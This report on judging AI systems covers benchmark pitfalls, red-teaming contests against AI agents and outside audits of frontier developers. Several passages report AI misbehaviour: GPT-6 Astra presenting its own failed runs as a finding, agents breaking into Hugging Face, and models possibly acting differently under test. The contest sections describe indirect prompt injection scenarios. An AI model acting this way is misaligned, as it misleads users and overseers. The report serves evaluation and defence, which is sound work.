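The format of the questions can affect a model's score as much as their content. EPRI (2025), a non-profit research organisation for the electricity industry, had 94 specialists prepare more than 2,100 questions and answers about power systems. Leading models scored 83–86% when the questions were multiple choice. When EPRI asked the same questions without the answer options, accuracy fell by 27 percentage points on average. A model can sometimes find the right option by ruling out the others, but an engineer diagnosing a faulty transformer has no such list to give it. Newer models would probably score higher on both versions, but a buyer needs to know which version a vendor's score comes from.

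### Contamination

If a benchmark's questions and answers were in a model's training data, the model can score well by recalling them, a problem known as contamination. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions and has memorised the answers to a random 30% of the full set. It will score 30% plus 60% of the remaining 70%, or 72%, and rank above a model that can solve 70% and has memorised nothing.

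Bean and colleagues expect contamination even when developers act in good faith. They report that models did significantly worse on new questions written to resemble GSM8K's, which suggests that memorization had raised the original scores. A slower form of the problem arises because researchers keep the training techniques that do well on a popular test and drop the others. Over time the techniques come to suit that test, even if no model has seen the answers.

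Test designers can put a unique string of characters in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. They can also write new questions regularly, or keep some questions secret. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines many benchmarks into one index, raised the share of hidden tests in its index from 20% to 45% in September 2026, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. Secret questions are harder to memorise, but a buyer can't check whether they resemble the buyer's own work.

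That revision also showed how much a ranking depends on the choice of tests, because the scores changed while the models stayed the same. Claude Fable 5.1 initially led GPT-6 Astra by 66 points to 61. Four days later, Artificial Analysis added new tests and removed one that had become too easy, and the lead narrowed to 57 against 55. Three days after that, with two more tests added, both models scored 53.

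### High scores and real work

A model can also lead a benchmark index and still fall short at a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real work tasks from Epoch AI, a research group. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, were at the top of Epoch's benchmark index. None of the six met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees.

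Epoch applied that standard in an earlier round with older models. For each task, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, listed the requirements that a human employee would have to meet and counted the share that each model's work satisfied. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%, but the requirements they missed were often the hard ones, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a small experiment on other models. It set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as an important finding about the models.

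Checking requirements by hand takes longer than running a program against a key, so the test is small. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the October round had 11 tasks, all from Epoch, which also set the standard. The results are therefore good evidence about Epoch's work but much weaker evidence about a law firm's. Epoch had removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably at the first attempt. This is reasonable for a test meant to find what models cannot do yet, but it lowers the average score.

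Developers also publish their own comparisons on professional work. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra, it reported a score 5.5 points above Fable 5.2's on a benchmark called Agents' Last Exam, at about 5% of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Astra's score covered 122 tasks and Fable's covered 113, because the leaderboard had excluded nine in which a fallback model was used. Nine tasks are enough to move an average by a few points. OpenAI also compared the two models at different reasoning settings, and it had an interest in the result.

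### From a model's score to a vendor's product

A vendor that advertises "the top-ranked model" is describing one component of its product. As with the booking assistant for clinics, how well the product works also depends on what the vendor builds around the model and how long it lets the model work on each request. Laboratories often report scores at the most thorough setting, but a vendor that pays for every word may choose a cheaper one.

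An experiment with robot arms shows how much the software around a model can affect its results. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that researchers at Robocurve had OpenAI's Astra use the arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts, at an average cost of $164 each. The researchers then changed the software so that the model could adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once. The same model succeeded in all 10 attempts, at about $13 each, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Ten attempts is a small sample, but a benchmark score for the model alone could not have predicted the difference.

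### How many cases a buyer needs

A buyer can learn more from a modest test of the finished product than from any leaderboard. Suppose a clinic collects 100 real requests, writes down the right outcome for each, and finds that the assistant handles 90 correctly. Its accuracy on all such requests is probably not exactly 90%, because another 100 requests would have given a slightly different result. Statisticians often use Wilson's formula for the likely range:

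(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *p* = 0.9, *n* = 100 and *z* = 1.96, the value for 95% confidence, the range is about 83% to 94%. A test this precise can expose a large exaggeration, like the one US regulators alleged when the company Workado advertised 98% accuracy for its detector of AI-written text. However, it can't reliably separate close competitors. If a second assistant gets 86 of another 100 requests right, the difference is 4 points, with a margin of error of about 9 points either way. The clinic would need roughly 500 requests for each product to distinguish a gap of that size from chance. It can use fewer if it gives both products the same requests and looks only at those where one succeeds and the other fails.

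Testing four times as many cases roughly halves the uncertainty. With 360 correct out of 400, the range narrows to between 87% and 93%. Dangerous errors are even harder to rule out. If an assistant makes none in 100 requests, its true rate of dangerous errors could still be as high as 3%, because an assistant with that rate would have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of making none.

The formula accounts only for chance variation in which requests are drawn, and assumes that the 100 requests are a random sample of those the product will face. If the receptionist picks the requests that are easiest to find, or the vendor supplies them, the range can be narrow but wrong. The clinic should therefore draw its requests at random from several ordinary weeks, remove patients' details, and withhold the answers from the vendor until the test is over. It should also count dangerous mistakes separately,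 because an assistant that offers a slightly inconvenient appointment ten times is much safer than one that ignores a caller's chest pain once.

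## Red-teaming: a public contest to break AI agents

Red-teaming means trying to make a system fail, whereas most benchmarks measure how it handles ordinary requests. The security company Gray Swan ran one of the largest public red-teaming contests from 8 March to 6 April 2025 with the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The targets were agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them take actions as well as produce text.

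### How the contest worked

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which people attacked 22 models in 44 invented scenarios. Each scenario gave an agent simulated tools and a set of rules, and gave the attacker a goal that required the agent to break those rules. In one scenario, the attacker had to get another patient's medical records. In another, a shopping agent knew that its user was 14, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun. Some attacks went directly through the chat. In others, known as indirect prompt injections, the attacker planted instructions in material that the agent would read while working.

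Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to break the agents, and some 62,000 succeeded. Gray Swan (2025) reported that 161 people shared $171,800 in prizes funded by AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories. The prizes rewarded speed, the number of successes, and being the first to break a given model in a given scenario. Five people tied for first place with 924 different successes each, so speed decided their order. The models appeared under code names, so contestants did not know whose model they were attacking.

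An AI judge made the first ruling on each submission. AISI helped calibrate it, and AISI's experts reviewed appeals by hand. The US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), joined as a co-judge only in the final week.

Appeals probably corrected mostly wrongful rejections. Contestants had a reason to appeal when they lost a prize, but nobody gained by appealing an attack that the judge had wrongly accepted. Zou and colleagues later applied a stricter automated judge before they reused the attacks as a benchmark. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) goes further and counts an attack as successful only when at least four of five judge models from different companies agree.

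### How the models compared

Attackers succeeded least often against Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning on, in 1.47% of attempts, and most often against Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, in 6.49%. OpenAI's GPT-4o had the lowest rate of any model not made by Anthropic, at 2.41%. But every model failed repeatedly in every scenario. Zou and colleagues also found that a model's size and general ability were poor predictors of how well it resisted attack, so a buyer cannot infer a model's security from its leaderboard rank.

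Seven of the 22 models are still anonymous in Gray Swan's results at their makers' request. The seven models' rates ranged from 2.99% to 4.64%.

The totals give an overall success rate of 3.4%, while Zou and colleagues report 12.7%, apparently because they divide by user sessions and Gray Swan divides by individual chats. Measured by session, indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%, which is a concern for any agent that reads email from strangers.

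The researchers then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. With one attempt per scenario, the models failed in 20% to 60% of scenarios. After ten attempts, most had failed in nearly all of them. An attacker who starts with other people's successful attacks is evidently much more dangerous than the average contestant.

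### Later contests and tests

Gray Swan's next contest with AISI covered only indirect prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes over three weeks, making about 272,000 attempts on 13 models across 41 scenarios. Of those attempts, 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack generally had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. In most scenarios, a conventional program checked what the agent had done and a language model scored the message, which is more reliable than using a language model for both.

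Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the final count, and Gemini in all 37. The lowest rate fell from 1.47% to 0.5%, but this does not measure progress because the scenarios were different and it was harder for attackers to succeed.

Dziemian and colleagues intend to run new rounds every quarter, since fixed security tests go out of date quickly. The benchmark from the 2025 contest was out of date by the summer of 2026. According to TechFeed, Claude models had come close to a perfect score on it, and a new benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks replaced it. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives the July results. Within 15 attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, 16.5% against Muse Spark, 20.0%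 against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 43.9% against the Luna version of GPT-5.6. Anthropic published these figures and helped develop the benchmark, so independent confirmation would be welcome, but the gaps are too wide to dismiss as noise.

### What a success rate can support

A single successful attack gives the developer a weakness to repair, but a success rate is harder to interpret. It measures the share of attacks that succeed, so a rate of 1.5% does not mean that 1.5% of a clinic's callers will get someone else's records. Contestants in the later contest also saw the whole preceding conversation and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers usually know less, and Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use.

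The failure rate also depends on which attacks are counted, so a vendor could truthfully quote any of three figures for Claude Opus 4.5. It failed in 0.5% of all attempts in the contest. When the researchers replayed 2,679 attacks that had each worked on at least one model, it failed 2.5% of the time. On a separate Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks, it failed in 4.7% of single attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

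Repeated attempts raise the odds. If an agent fails in 1% of attacks and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one failure in *n* attempts is

1 − 0.99^*n*

This gives 10% after 10 attempts, 63% after 100 and 95% after 300.

As with the clinic's 100 test requests, a red team that finds no failures can only put an upper limit on the failure rate. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the team can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the 95% upper limit after *n* unsuccessful attempts is 3/*n*.

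*Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) tested newer models against several well-known attacks that had high success rates on older ones. None of 40 attempts worked. In a larger set of multi-step tasks, two newer models had no failures in 140 valid attempts. This is good evidence that the old success rates do not apply to newer models. But even if all the attempts were independent, no failures in 40 attempts is compatible with a failure rate of 7%, and none in 140 with a rate of 2%.

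Both calculations use the same success rate for every attempt, but a real attacker learns. Suppose the attacker succeeds 1% of the time for 50 attempts, learns what the agent is sensitive to, and then succeeds 5% of the time for the next 50. The chance of at least one success is then 95% (1 − 0.99^50 × 0.95^50), compared with 63% if the rate stays at 1%. A clean run of 300 attempts is also optimistic, because it limits the success rate only of attacks like those the team tried, and the next attacker may have a better idea. In the later contest, successes against several models became more frequent after some thousands of attempts, possibly because someone had found an approach that worked and reused it. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

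Measured failure rates can also be lower than the formula predicts. Claude Opus 4.5's failure rate on the strong-attack benchmark rose from 4.7% at one attempt to 33.6% at ten and 63% at 100, whereas independent attempts would have given 38% at ten and 99% at 100. This is probably because an average mixes easy scenarios with hard ones. If an agent fails 2% of the time in half of its scenarios and never in the other half, its average is 1%, but 100 attempts in a randomly chosen scenario produce a failure only 43% of the time. An attacker who can choose the scenario will pick a weak one, where 100 attempts produce a failure 87% of the time.

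### Who runs red teams, and who sees the results

Public contests are unusual. Companies more often test their own models, hire specialists, work with a government institute, or offer a bug bounty, a standing reward for anyone who reports a valid flaw.

| Arrangement | Main strength | Main weakness | Who sees the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house team | Knows the system and can test it early | Works for the company it is testing | The company, which decides what to publish |
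| Contracted specialists | Bring skills and methods the company lacks | Depend on the client for pay and access | The client; the contract governs publication |
| Government institute | Has no product to sell | Needs the developer's cooperation to test unreleased models | The institute and often the developer; the public sees what the institute publishes |
| Bug bounty | Attracts many people and pays only for real flaws | Does not count failed attempts, so it gives no success rate | The company; its rules say whether the finder may publish |
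| Public contest | Sets many attackers on the same targets and counts every attempt | Covers only the chosen scenarios, and prizes steer the effort | Sponsors and institutes get attack data; the public gets summaries |

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, sees outside testing as a complement to internal work. Its report *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) acknowledges that results depend heavily on the testers' skill and that even expert teams may miss new forms of attack. OpenAI has given independent organisations access to unfinished versions of its models since GPT-4, and lets them use their own methods.

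Public contests began partly as a response to secrecy. Foreign Policy's *Inside the White House-Backed Effort to Hack AI* (2023) describes one at the DEF CON hacker conference in Las Vegas, where people queued for 50-minute turns on models from eight companies. The organisers wanted to open up testing that companies usually keep private.

The results of the Gray Swan contests are only partly public. In 2025 the laboratories that co-sponsored the contest received the full set of attacks. After the later contest, each participating laboratory received the attacks on its own models and on models with downloadable weights, and the British and American institutes received everything. The public got the success rates, the testing software and 95 attacks on an Alibaba model, none of which had worked on any closed model. Holding back working attacks is sensible, but it means buyers have to trust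 the published summary.

Government institutes can publish comparisons that a developer would not commission. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* cites CAISI's earlier finding that DeepSeek's models were easier to hijack than leading American ones. It also argues that contests can help users choose between models, because the number of successful attacks differed sharply from model to model and did not depend only on how capable the model was.

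### Vague scope and patchy reporting

The best-known criticism of red-teaming is *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (January 2024), in which Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six exercises, including OpenAI's on GPT-4, and surveyed the research literature. They found no agreement on its purpose, which version of a system testers should attack, who should take part, or what should happen afterwards. The organisers had published specific examples of harmful behaviour in only three of the six cases. Testers with little time tended to attack whatever was easy to break, leaving harder risks untested. Feffer and colleagues thought red-teaming useful, but wrote that offering it as a cure for every risk "verges on security theater".

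They proposed a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise. The 2025 contest's organisers settled many of them well by fixing the attackers' goals, defining success and publishing the number of attempts. But the results omit seven models' names, and a success rate cannot show whether anyone repaired the weaknesses.

Organisers still decide which harms count. *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'* (Weedon, 2025) makes this point about a $500,000 contest in which OpenAI asked for previously unreported flaws. That rule rewards discovery but gives contestants little reason to check whether OpenAI has dealt with known flaws.

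Attackers adapt, as CAISI stresses, so a security test that never changes soon stops measuring security. That is a good reason not to standardise the choice of attacks. But testers should still report the number of attempts, the version of the model and the definition of success.

Progress on reporting has been modest. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for how developers report evaluations, but it starts with benchmarks for chemical and biological dangers. In August 2025 the Frontier Model Forum acknowledged that assessors' results were hard to compare because there were no technical standards for evaluating frontier capabilities. In December, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found that more companies were running internal and external evaluations, but judged the range of risks narrow, the validity weak and the external reviews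 "far from independent". OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) makes recommendations that the company hopes will inform future standards. These may well be good, but the evaluators would be testing OpenAI's own products.

### What a small buyer gets

The clinic with the booking assistant could learn from these contests that the underlying model is harder to manipulate than competing models, which would be a sensible reason to prefer it. But as with benchmark scores, what the vendor builds around the model can change the result completely.

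In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, reported by VentureBeat, none of 200 attack attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards. Over 200 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeded was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. A vendor that used the 0% result to advertise a product that works through a screen would badly mislead buyers, even though the figure is accurate for the model.

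The successor models resist attacks much better, but the same caution applies. Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Those tests used Anthropic's own software, not a vendor's.

The clinic should therefore ask whether anyone has attacked the complete product, with its calendar and text-message service connected. A useful report includes the version tested, the test date, the number of attempts, what counted as a success and whether the attackers could learn from their failures. It also includes what the vendor fixed and whether the attackers tried again afterwards. Because products change, some schemes require regular retesting, such as the quarterly tests under the AIUC-1 standard. The clinic's staff can add a rough check by trying, on a demonstration calendar, to get the assistant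 to reveal or cancel another patient's appointment, though a failed attempt is little evidence that the product is secure.

### Who checks the red team

Gray Swan is an example of how business interests in this market can overlap. It ranks models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which are also its customers, according to Forbes BiH's *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*. Its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. The company uses data from its contests to train Shade, an automated attacker, and also sells software that blocks attacks. It recently raised $40 million at a valuation of $200 million and has 20 large corporate customers.

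None of this shows that the rankings are biased, and OpenAI's best model finished behind Anthropic's best in both contests. But a firm has an interest in staying on good terms with developers it depends on for money and access, and if it sells protection, it benefits when buyers are worried.

Selling training data creates a separate problem. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists Gray Swan among the sources of attacks used in the model's safety training. A supplier that also tests a model it helped train needs new attacks, or the test will have the same flaw as a benchmark whose answers were in the training data.

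A clinic or small vendor has no recognised register of competent AI red teams to consult. The Frontier Model Forum described qualification and accreditation standards for outside assessors as at an early stage. Brundage and colleagues propose a tiered accreditation programme and a body that would oversee auditors and could revoke their accreditation. Their plan is for auditors of frontier developers, so it might not cover a firm that spends two days attacking booking assistants.

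This leaves the buyer with a credence good again, because a report of no weaknesses may mean that the product is strong or that the testers were weak. A vendor can partly tell which is true by planting known weaknesses in a test copy of its product before the red team starts. If the team finds only one of five, its clean report on everything else deserves little trust. Finding all five would justify more trust, although real weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

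## Outside audits of frontier developers: METR's reviews of Anthropic and the White House accord

An auditor checks what a company claims about itself, often using records that aren't public. Anthropic has let the non-profit evaluator METR do this several times since October 2025. Anthropic writes a report arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR then reads the report along with confidential material and publishes its opinion.

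### The pilot review of October 2025

In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a catastrophe through misaligned actions to be very low, but not fully negligible. A model is misaligned when it pursues aims its developers did not intend. The report was practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose.

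The argument covered nine ways in which Claude Opus 4 might do such damage, such as poisoning the training data of later models. It also relied on the general claims that the model was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably cover its tracks on them, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how the check worked. On 20 August Anthropic gave a small METR team an unredacted draft of the report. It later shared a critique by another Anthropic team, samples from earlier safety tests, and the internal evidence behind a decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a capability threshold. METR also sent Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant capability. Anthropic completed the checklist, but METR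 could not publish the answers.

In one answer, Anthropic indicated that training put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning, which developers read to find out why a model acted as it did. A reviewer with only the finished report would have had no reason to ask about this, but METR asked for details. Anthropic then investigated, found that the pressure may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

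Other checks were limited. METR wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to see whether their accounts matched. Anthropic asked for volunteers and let METR contact staff privately, but by publication METR had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 than into earlier models.

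The redactions were small and covered how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its models differ across generations, and the state of its internal research. METR, which had read the redacted text, judged the redactions justified on balance and confirmed that the public version marked each one. It said the only redactions that mattered to its assessment concerned the computing estimates and the differences between Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1.

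METR agreed that the risk was low. An earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones. The final version lists three significant and nine minor issues, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. METR rated none as critical, its term for an issue likely to change the main conclusion. Under a nondisclosure agreement, Anthropic had the right to check the review before publication, and it made no changes to the text.

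### Two reviews in the spring of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic made a similar claim about Claude Opus 4.6. This time METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the evidence METR received: a version of the report including five passages Anthropic removed from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR published two reviews in March, one of the original report and one of Anthropic's revised version. It recommends the first review to readers. This is good practice, because a review of the revised version alone would not show how many corrections the report needed.

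METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it found several supporting claims weak. Anthropic's tests had missed some mild misbehaviour, so METR suspected that they had missed other cases too. It also worried that the model might behave differently when it recognised a test. METR was confident partly because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that no auditor can have before a model's release.

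The May review was harsher. It covered Anthropic's claim that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. Anthropic based this claim partly on a survey of how people inside the company used the model. METR objected that the survey was too small, that its answer options were too coarse, that it was poorly framed, and that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". METR had no specific redactions to assess.

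METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. A financial auditor could not sign a clean opinion for a company with inadequate books, even if the auditor thought its profit figure was probably right. METR's reviews have no equivalent of a clean opinion, so METR can accept a conclusion and reject the argument for it.

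### Agreement without confidence

Anthropic's next report was published in August 2026 and is 186 pages long. It raised the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists. The misalignment part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. It also includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which is not a third-party check because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

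METR's response, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared on 20 October. The reviewers call it relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, though METR made minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments. The internal version contained examples withheld from the public, which led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

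The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". These judgements are consistent because the reviewers based the first mainly on the models' limited abilities, and gave much less weight to the safeguards or to the training meant to give the models good aims.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let *M* be the chance that a model has a dangerous aim nobody has detected, *C* the chance that such a model is able to cause a catastrophe, and *F* the chance that the safeguards then fail. The overall risk is

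*R* = *M* × *C* × *F*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer can only place *M* between 1% and 30% and *F* between 10% and 50%, but has good reason to put *C* at 1%. The risk is then between 0.001% and 0.15%, which the reviewer can call low without ruling out misalignment. If a later model raises *C* to 50%, the same ranges for *M* and *F* give a risk between 0.05% and 7.5%.

METR's agreement applies only to the models it considered, and it gets weaker as models improve. Jurkovic and colleagues were also not confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk. This is an unusual admission for an auditor, and customers who quote the review should include it.

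### The closer look in November

METR had meanwhile been assessing in more depth how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It had about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks around twice as fast as a year earlier, and found that the public August report understated the acceleration.

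METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out alongside this assessment on 5 November. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations of future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on observations of current models. The timing suggests a connection, but does not show that the review caused the announcement.

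Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's review. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended heavily on the redacted material. The redactions limited how METR could communicate its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that they make METR's work harder to check. He defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up.

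In 2025 METR saw relatively little that the public could not, and outsiders could follow most of its argument. In November 2026 it saw far more and reached a sharper conclusion, but readers had to take more of the argument on trust. Who the auditor is and who pays for the work therefore matter more when the auditor has greater access.

### Access and money

The terms changed during that assessment. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and the use of internal tools, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Their access is broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's risk assessors.

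Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague working on alignment. The company withholds customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers and its models' architecture, because evaluators may also work for other companies. It says it will generally try to share architecture details when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team's work secret even from METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

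The largest change is that Anthropic gave up its right to veto publication and can now demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction is excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted content.

METR is the only evaluator with these terms. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluators. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and may publish without approval.

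Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners have access by law, so a bank cannot remove them, whereas METR's access comes from an agreement with the company it examines.

METR's reviews raise fewer financial concerns than most audits. KSL reports that METR is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations. AI companies give it free access to models and free tokens, the units in which they meter use, and METR spends these on research and engineering as well as on evaluations. Anthropic requires that evaluators hold no equity in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. METR clearly meets the financial requirement, but it is less clear that it meets the operational one, since an evaluator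 that lost access to the leading models would find it hard to do its job. Still, free tokens give a company less influence over an evaluator than a fee would, and experimental evidence on who pays auditors suggests that fees can change what they report.

### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would get employee-like access at OpenAI too. The company was under pressure because its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July. Two METR employees and a third researcher had investigated the break-in on site for six days in all. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated significantly worse than a human researcher's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

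OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table draws on their own announcements and on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
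| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, and publishes some findings |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of trial-and-error training; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI pays for computing but pays no fee |

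Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the limits on Transluce's access, which it says is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI must approve each person Transluce sends, decides on requests for further access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models. It will, however, report which requests OpenAI declined and how that affected its conclusions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

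Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) likewise stresses the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of the work. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employee interviews unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. OpenAI calls this confirmation an attestation, but in ISO/IEC's terms it is a declaration, since the company is vouching for itself.

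Critics quickly compared this with Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She values interviews because employees tell an assessor what it has missed. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list.

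Mother Jones, which discloses that its parent company is suing OpenAI, goes further and argues that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI decide so much about what the assessors see. It cites a footnote in which OpenAI concedes that METR's assessment will be less expansive than METR had proposed. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the four assessors are good choices and is glad of the work, since nobody forced OpenAI to arrange it, but he agrees that it falls short of the pledge.

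He is right on both counts, and the four arrangements deserve different amounts of trust. Transluce and Apollo have written down what they may not do and can tell the public when it matters. Mowshowitz observes that Goodfire's work looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may be excellent and make models safer, but work done mainly for a company's own researchers resembles an internal check more than an audit.

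### Four levels of assurance

Because the terms in use differ so much, a reader learns very little from the phrase "independently assessed." The four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues are a more exact scale.

At Level 1, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time, with some non-public information, and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 2, they have more time and more information, including about how the organisation works, so they can check more of the company's statements against other evidence. Levels 3 and 4 move towards continuous auditing that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. Level 4 is meant to be strong enough for rival governments to rely on in a treaty.

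METR's pilot review fits Level 1. It lasted about two months, covered particular models and depended on Anthropic's written answers, with one interview as a cross-check. The October 2026 review used a single document and ranks no higher than Level 1. The November assessment used internal data and staff interviews, so it comes closer to Level 2. The embedded team could reach Level 2 if Anthropic keeps to its terms. The OpenAI pilots mostly look like Level 1 with better access to a few things. These placements are approximate because neither METR nor the companies have published a grade.

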